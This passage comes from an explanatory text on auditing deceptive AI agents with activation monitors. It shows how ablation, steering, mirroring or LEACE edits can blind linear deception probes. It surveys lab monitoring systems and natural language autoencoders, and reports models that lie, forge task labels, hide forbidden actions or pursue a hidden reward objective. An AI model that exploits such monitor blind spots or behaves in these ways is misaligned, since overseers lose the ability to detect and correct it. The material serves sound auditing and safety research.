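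Suppose a similar monitor raises an alarm whenever the activations $h$ carry more than 3 units of a secrecy direction $d$. In the three-number example from earlier, $h = (2, 3, 6)$ carries 3.6, so the alarm sounds. After ablation, $h' \cdot d = 0$ on every token, so the alarm cannot sound even if the agent goes on lying by some other means. An auditor who uses the same direction for the edit and the check will therefore get a clean result whether or not the agent still lies.

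Other edits distort the reading in different ways. Steering with α = −5 lowers every reading by 5, so 3.6 becomes −1.4. The differences between tokens stay the same, so the auditor can correct for the edit by lowering the alarm threshold from 3 to −2. The mirror method is more misleading because it can change the order of tokens. In the earlier example, with an honesty threshold of 4, a token at 1 moved to 7 while a token at 5 stayed at 5. A monitor reading honesty after the edit would rate the originally least honest token as the most honest.

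LEACE hides a concept from linear monitors more thoroughly than other edits do. Because its guarantee covers every linear classifier, training a new linear monitor on the edited activations wouldn't help. The model's non-linear layers may still be able to use the concept, so the model could still deceive while linear monitors on those activations miss it.

If the edit runs at one layer, the monitor can read the activations just before it. If the auditor has edited every layer or changed the weights, no untouched activations remain, but they can keep a copy of the original model, run it on the edited agent's transcripts, and apply the monitor to the copy's activations. *AgentDecept* shows that this can work, since its falsification probe detected Gemini's lies from the activations of a different model. But the copy processes only the transcript, so the monitor would miss a plan that left no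 trace in the text.

A developer who deletes a feature loses a signal that might have helped explain a later incident. If a monitor already detects the feature reliably, leaving the feature in place and acting on the monitor's alarms may be safer than deleting it.

### What laboratories do now

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If a developer with a similar system deleted a direction that the probes read, the probes would stop flagging activity, and later layers that examined only flagged activity would miss any deception that remained.

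OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing. The test plan for an edited agent is similar, and so is the reason for combining methods. Fixed evaluations are repeatable, but they measure only known risks, and a model may recognise them.

Anthropic's auditors now use natural language autoencoders on models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the describing model and the reconstructing model as copies of the model under study, and reward the first for descriptions that let the second reconstruct the activation accurately. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the quality of the result is

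$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and some descriptions contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and a claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. An auditor should treat a description as a lead to investigate. If a description mentions hiding an unreadable attachment, the auditor should look for the same idea on nearby tokens and then test it by changing the errand.

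The researchers can test a description of a model's activations by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description of its activations at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions of the description. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This edit is also temporary and is meant to check the auditor's understanding. The researchers also used the method in a simplified setting to change which answers Opus 4.6 expected to earn a reward.

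In the auditing game with the hidden reward-model objective, agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents without them, and could do so without seeing the training data. This is an advance on the original game, in which the training documents revealed the objective.

Lindsey's team has moved towards monitoring and finding root causes for two reasons. First, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Second, models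 have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted.

Neither aim requires anyone to delete a feature. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Anthropic's researchers looked through the training data and found foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They did not ablate a feature for Russian speakers, as an auditor following the repair in the opening story might have done. The equivalent for the agent that forged the label would be to check whether its training had scored forged labels as completed errands.
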